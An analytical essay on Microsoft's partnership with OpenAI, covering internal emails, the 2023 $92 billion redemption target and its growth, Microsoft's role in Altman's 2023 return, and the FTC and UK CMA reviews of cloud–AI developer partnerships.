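In August 2017, Altman wanted computing from Microsoft that he thought would cost about $300 million at list prices. Jason Zander, who ran Azure, told Satya Nadella the deal would make sense only if it brought in more than $500 million in extra revenue, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning an interchangeable supplier of chips.

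Scott also worried that OpenAI would "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and criticise Azure in public if Microsoft refused, but he wasn't sure that avoiding this was worth the price. Microsoft declined, and OpenAI took a project on the video game Dota 2 to Google instead, GeekWire reported. These emails make it hard to argue that Microsoft had long planned to capture OpenAI, because its executives mostly doubted at this stage that OpenAI was worth the money.

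An email Scott wrote on March 7, 2018 was more awkward for Microsoft. He wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its plans for a for-profit company. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open project to gather talent so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for-profit thing on its back", according to GeekWire. Musk's lawyers used the email to argue that Microsoft knew OpenAI was abandoning its mission. It shows that a senior Microsoft executive saw the problem more than a year before the company first invested, but Scott didn't know whether the donors had agreed to the change. OpenAI's defence was that Musk had discussed a for-profit structure and wanted to control it.

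By April 2022, Microsoft was worried about depending on OpenAI. GeekWire reported that Nadella warned in an email against making the same mistake with OpenAI that IBM had made with Microsoft. In the 1980s, IBM let Microsoft, then a small supplier, provide the operating system for its personal computer, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business. This fear helps explain why Microsoft later insisted on rights to OpenAI's technology and trained its own models.

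### The $92 billion target

In January 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo about the planned $10 billion investment in OpenAI. It set out a "target redemption amount" of $92 billion, about seven times Microsoft's total investment of $13 billion. From 2025, the target would rise by 20% a year, on top of adjustments for inflation, until OpenAI had paid it, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026).

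The FTC had noted in its 2025 report that the press was already describing $92 billion as the cap on Microsoft's profits. The yearly increase matters more, because it makes the cap much less of a limit. Leaving out inflation and assuming that each increase applies to the previous year's total, the target after n increases is:

target = $92 billion × 1.2ⁿ

| Year, if the first increase came in 2025 | Increases | Target |
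|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0 | $92.0 billion |
| 2025 | 1 | $110.4 billion |
| 2026 | 2 | $132.5 billion |
| 2027 | 3 | $159.0 billion |
| 2028 | 4 | $190.8 billion |
| 2029 | 5 | $228.9 billion |
| 2030 | 6 | $274.7 billion |

At this rate the target doubles in about 3.8 years, which matches the claim by Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, that it would more than double in less than four years. By 2030 the target would be 21 times Microsoft's investment.

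OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029, so it would have paid little toward the target before then. The target would have risen by about $46 billion in 2030 alone. If OpenAI had paid Microsoft less than that in 2030, it would have ended the year further from the target than it started. OpenAI's cap on investors' profits was supposed to leave the rest for the nonprofit, but on these terms Microsoft might never have reached its cap.

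David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk about the nonprofit's share. OpenAI would have had to pay out $275 billion to meet all its investors' targets, with $6.08 billion (about 2.2%) going to the nonprofit and a third going to Microsoft. The nonprofit was also entitled to whatever was left after everyone reached their targets, but each 20% increase in the targets reduced that remainder.

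Schizer's figures are a fair criticism of the 2023 agreement, but they apply less to OpenAI today because the October 2025 restructuring replaced the targets with shares. The nonprofit received 26% of the new company, a stake that OpenAI's representatives testified was worth nearly $200 billion. In exchange, the nonprofit gave up its claim on all profits above the investors' caps. That claim would have been worth more only if OpenAI had made enormous profits before the caps grew too high to reach.

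Microsoft's 27% stake would be worth roughly $200 billion, slightly more than the nonprofit's. On paper, Microsoft had therefore already exceeded its 2026 target of $132.5 billion, though the gain would shrink if OpenAI's valuation fell.

Microsoft had collected far less. In recorded testimony, Michael Wetter, who works on corporate development at Microsoft, put its total revenue from the relationship at about $9.5 billion through September 2025, according to Quartz. That was less than Microsoft had committed to invest in OpenAI, more than six years after its first investment. The total excludes most of the $24.1 billion that Microsoft booked from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. It also doesn't subtract what Microsoft spent to build and run the data centres that earned the revenue.

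This gives some support to Nadella's defence. When Molo remarked that $92 billion was "not bad", Nadella told him to write down "zero" and "negative" as well, because Microsoft could have lost everything. The memo also set a target, which shows what Microsoft would earn if OpenAI succeeded but not how likely Microsoft thought that was.

The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM.'* concludes that Microsoft invested because Nadella thought his company would otherwise become irrelevant. That reads a lot into one email, but the broader claim that Microsoft had a commercial motive is well supported. Nadella testified that the funding was commercial from the start, described the early computing discounts as a way to win publicity, and said Microsoft had negotiated for the best deal it could get. He also knew little about what the nonprofit did.

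A commercial motive was neither secret nor unlawful. Musk needed to show that Microsoft knew it was helping OpenAI's leaders break a promise to donors. Scott's email is the best published evidence of that knowledge, but no jury has decided whether it is sufficient to prove it.

### Microsoft's part in Altman's return

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, and reinstated him within days. The trial and a British investigation produced separate accounts of what Microsoft did during those days.

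By Saturday, Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to employ OpenAI's staff. He testified that he feared they would leave en masse and didn't want competitors to recruit them. He never got a clear explanation from the board and called its handling of the affair "amateur city".

Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us". It meant that employees who threatened to resign could all move to one company and keep working together, instead of having to find other jobs. Ilya Sutskever, another director, changed his vote because he thought the turmoil would destroy OpenAI. He called the decision "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra.

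The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) studied Altman's dismissal and return to determine whether Microsoft had taken control of OpenAI. After reading internal documents from both companies, it concluded in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver". The board had dismissed Altman for reasons unrelated to the partnership and had given Microsoft less than an hour's notice. The CMA thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's executives and staff had organised the petition that put the most pressure on the board.

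The accounts differ most on the choice of new directors. The CMA found that Microsoft gave its views through Altman and did not play a decisive role. In court, Nadella acknowledged messages in which he had vetoed some candidates and approved others. He said he had mostly proposed general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety".

These accounts are compatible because Microsoft influenced who sat on OpenAI's board even though it had no seat there and Nadella had no legal right to veto anyone. The outgoing directors made the appointments and could have ignored him, but that would have been risky because most of their staff had just threatened to leave for Microsoft.

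### What the FTC's staff found

The FTC instead used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information from companies for a study without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 it sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic, and it published its staff's report a year later. To protect trade secrets, the staff removed most details that would identify the company behind each quotation.

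**Control.** At least one partnership gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. At least some of the companies recognised internally that the cloud partner might buy the developer outright, although others were less keen. One person served on Microsoft's and OpenAI's boards at the same time for more than three years.

One developer effectively had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold directly. It could not release a new model through its own service first, or offer a better version there to draw customers away from the cloud. Such a term can weaken competition even if the developer is free to sell through other clouds, because the developer cannot make its own service more attractive than its partner's.

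The internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw their investment in a developer and the developer's commitment to buy computing as linked, although one cloud company had said publicly that separate teams decided on the two. One company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another reasoned that its risk was limited because it could resell the computing or use it itself if the developer ran out of money. OpenAI's suppliers rely on the same argument today, at a much larger scale.

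The cloud partners learned much more sensitive information than an ordinary supplier would. One received weekly revenue trends and customer numbers from the developer's own sales. Another valued its partnership as a "crystal ball" that would show, years ahead, what data centres AI would need. At least one had access to the output of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on that output. Some partnerships also let the companies place engineers inside each other's teams, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Nadella later testified that Microsoft could place 20 employees at OpenAI, and eventually one for every ten OpenAI employees.

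The most revealing document about motives came from a cloud company that wanted partnerships to "serve as a bridge until our own model is competitive". The company's name was removed, so readers outside the FTC can't be sure which company wrote it. The description fits Google least well, because Google was already training leading models. Microsoft and Amazon have since done what it describes, using their partners' models while they built up teams to train replacements.

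The FTC's staff did not assess whether any of this was illegal or had harmed competition. They listed areas to watch, including whether developers would find it too costly to change clouds. OpenAI's public code suggests the company was still moving to Azure 17 months after its 2019 deal with Microsoft. FTC chair Lina Khan went further when the report came out, saying such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need.

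Two of the five commissioners thought even the list went too far. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025), which Melissa Holyoak joined, supported publishing the report but advised readers to skip that part or read it "with tremendous skepticism". Ferguson argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry. This is a reasonable objection to the predictions, but it doesn't apply to the documents, which he agreed were valuable.

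### The British decisions

The CMA considered the narrower question of whether each partnership counted as a merger it could review under UK law. Two companies can "merge" in this sense without either buying the other, because the law recognises three levels of control.

The lowest level of control is material influence, where one company can significantly affect another's commercial policy. Above that is de facto control, where it can decide the policy in practice, and then legal control. A move from one level to the next also counts as a merger. But the CMA can act only if the target has sufficient UK sales or the two companies together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK, and only within four months after the merger takes place or becomes public.

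| | Amazon–Anthropic | Google–Anthropic | Microsoft–OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | September 2024 | November 2024 | March 2025 |
| Control in question | Material influence | Material influence | A rise from material influence to de facto control |
| Finding on control | Left undecided | No material influence | High material influence, but not de facto control |
| Finding on size | Too small on both tests | UK sales too small; market share left undecided | Left undecided |

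The CMA dropped the Amazon case because Anthropic was too small, with UK sales of no more than £70 million. It therefore did not decide how much influence Amazon had over Anthropic (*Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, 2024). The CMA redacted one of Amazon's rights in that document but disclosed it in the *Summary of phase 1 decision*. Anthropic had to tell Amazon first about any possible change of control, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer. This would give Amazon a chance to stop a rival from buying Anthropic, but only by outbidding it.

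The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) went further and found that Google did not have material influence. Google's shares carried no votes, it had no seat on the board, and its agreements to supply computing and sell Claude were not exclusive. Google did have a right to advise Anthropic's managers on major business issues, under a side letter first signed in October 2022, but other investors had the same or similar rights, so this right didn't give Google a special position. The CMA learned about it only in April 2024, while investigating Amazon.

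The Microsoft case was much closer. Microsoft conceded that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019. OpenAI at first denied even that, but in September 2024 it told the CMA about the pressure Microsoft could apply and gave examples. By then, OpenAI was planning to restructure and negotiating with Microsoft, so it had its own reasons to complain.

The internal documents supported OpenAI's later account. In the first half of 2023, for example, OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration never happened. Microsoft could also put pressure on OpenAI through the computing it supplied. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" but could not decide OpenAI's policy, because OpenAI had found new investors and made deals that did not suit Microsoft.

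The CMA, which had access to OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft, wrote that OpenAI kept exclusive rights to IP relating to AGI. Some reports from the trial described the AGI clause differently, saying that the contract gave Microsoft rights to AGI.

Microsoft's influence over OpenAI since 2019 was enough to count as a merger, but the CMA had not investigated it at the time and was now too late. Musk's case also ended because it came too late. In both his case and this part of the British one, the most important events had happened years before anyone outside the partnership understood their importance.

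### Whether the partnerships are mergers in effect

Some regulators worry these deals are "quasi-mergers", according to PYMNTS's *UK Clears Google's AI Investment in Anthropic*. A large company can get much of what it would gain by buying a developer, including its technology, staff, business plans and a say in its decisions, without the review that a purchase would bring.

The CMA accepted a version of this argument when it treated Microsoft's 2024 deal with the startup Inflection as a merger, although Microsoft had not bought the company. Linklaters' *The rise of 'intelligent' partnerships* (2024) explains that the CMA did so because Microsoft took on Inflection's core team and gained access to its IP. The CMA cleared the deal because Inflection had little business in the UK. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, kept their teams and still decide which models to build.

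The best evidence that OpenAI had not merged with Microsoft is its 2026 deal with Amazon, Microsoft's largest competitor in cloud computing. Microsoft reportedly considered suing over the deal, which a subsidiary could not have made. By contrast, DeepMind, which Google bought outright, failed even to get a more independent legal structure.

The later loosening of exclusivity doesn't show what the partnership was like before. Microsoft first relaxed its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing on January 21, 2025, six weeks before the CMA's decision. The CMA wrote that it reached its conclusion "particularly in light of recent developments" that made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft, so it might have decided differently a year earlier.

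Microsoft may have relaxed the terms partly to satisfy regulators. It had given up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, during the investigation. But the companies also had a good commercial reason to relax the terms, because OpenAI's need for computing had grown quickly. An investigation can change a partnership even if it ends without a finding, though it is hard to tell how much of this change was due to the regulators.

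The CMA also warned that a partnership can harm competition without being a merger, and its decision on Microsoft did not rule out such harm. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (2025) noted that the UK was still investigating Microsoft's cloud business separately. The CMA had provisionally found in that inquiry that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had strong positions in supplying the computing that AI needs.

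The main competition concern has since changed. In 2023, Microsoft could have used its exclusive rights to keep OpenAI's models off other clouds. By late 2026, the leading clouds could sell both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which is better for customers. But Microsoft and Amazon each own part of both developers, and a company that owns shares in two competitors gains less when one takes business from the other. Neither the FTC study nor the British decisions examined this overlapping ownership, because each looked at one investor and one developer at a time, before Microsoft had invested in Anthropic or Amazon in OpenAI.

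Anthropic's size would probably no longer stop the CMA from reviewing a new deal. The £70 million sales threshold was worth about $88 million at the exchange rate the CMA used in November 2024, or about 2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The CMA would still need to find that an investor had gained a new level of control, and non-voting shares make that harder to show.
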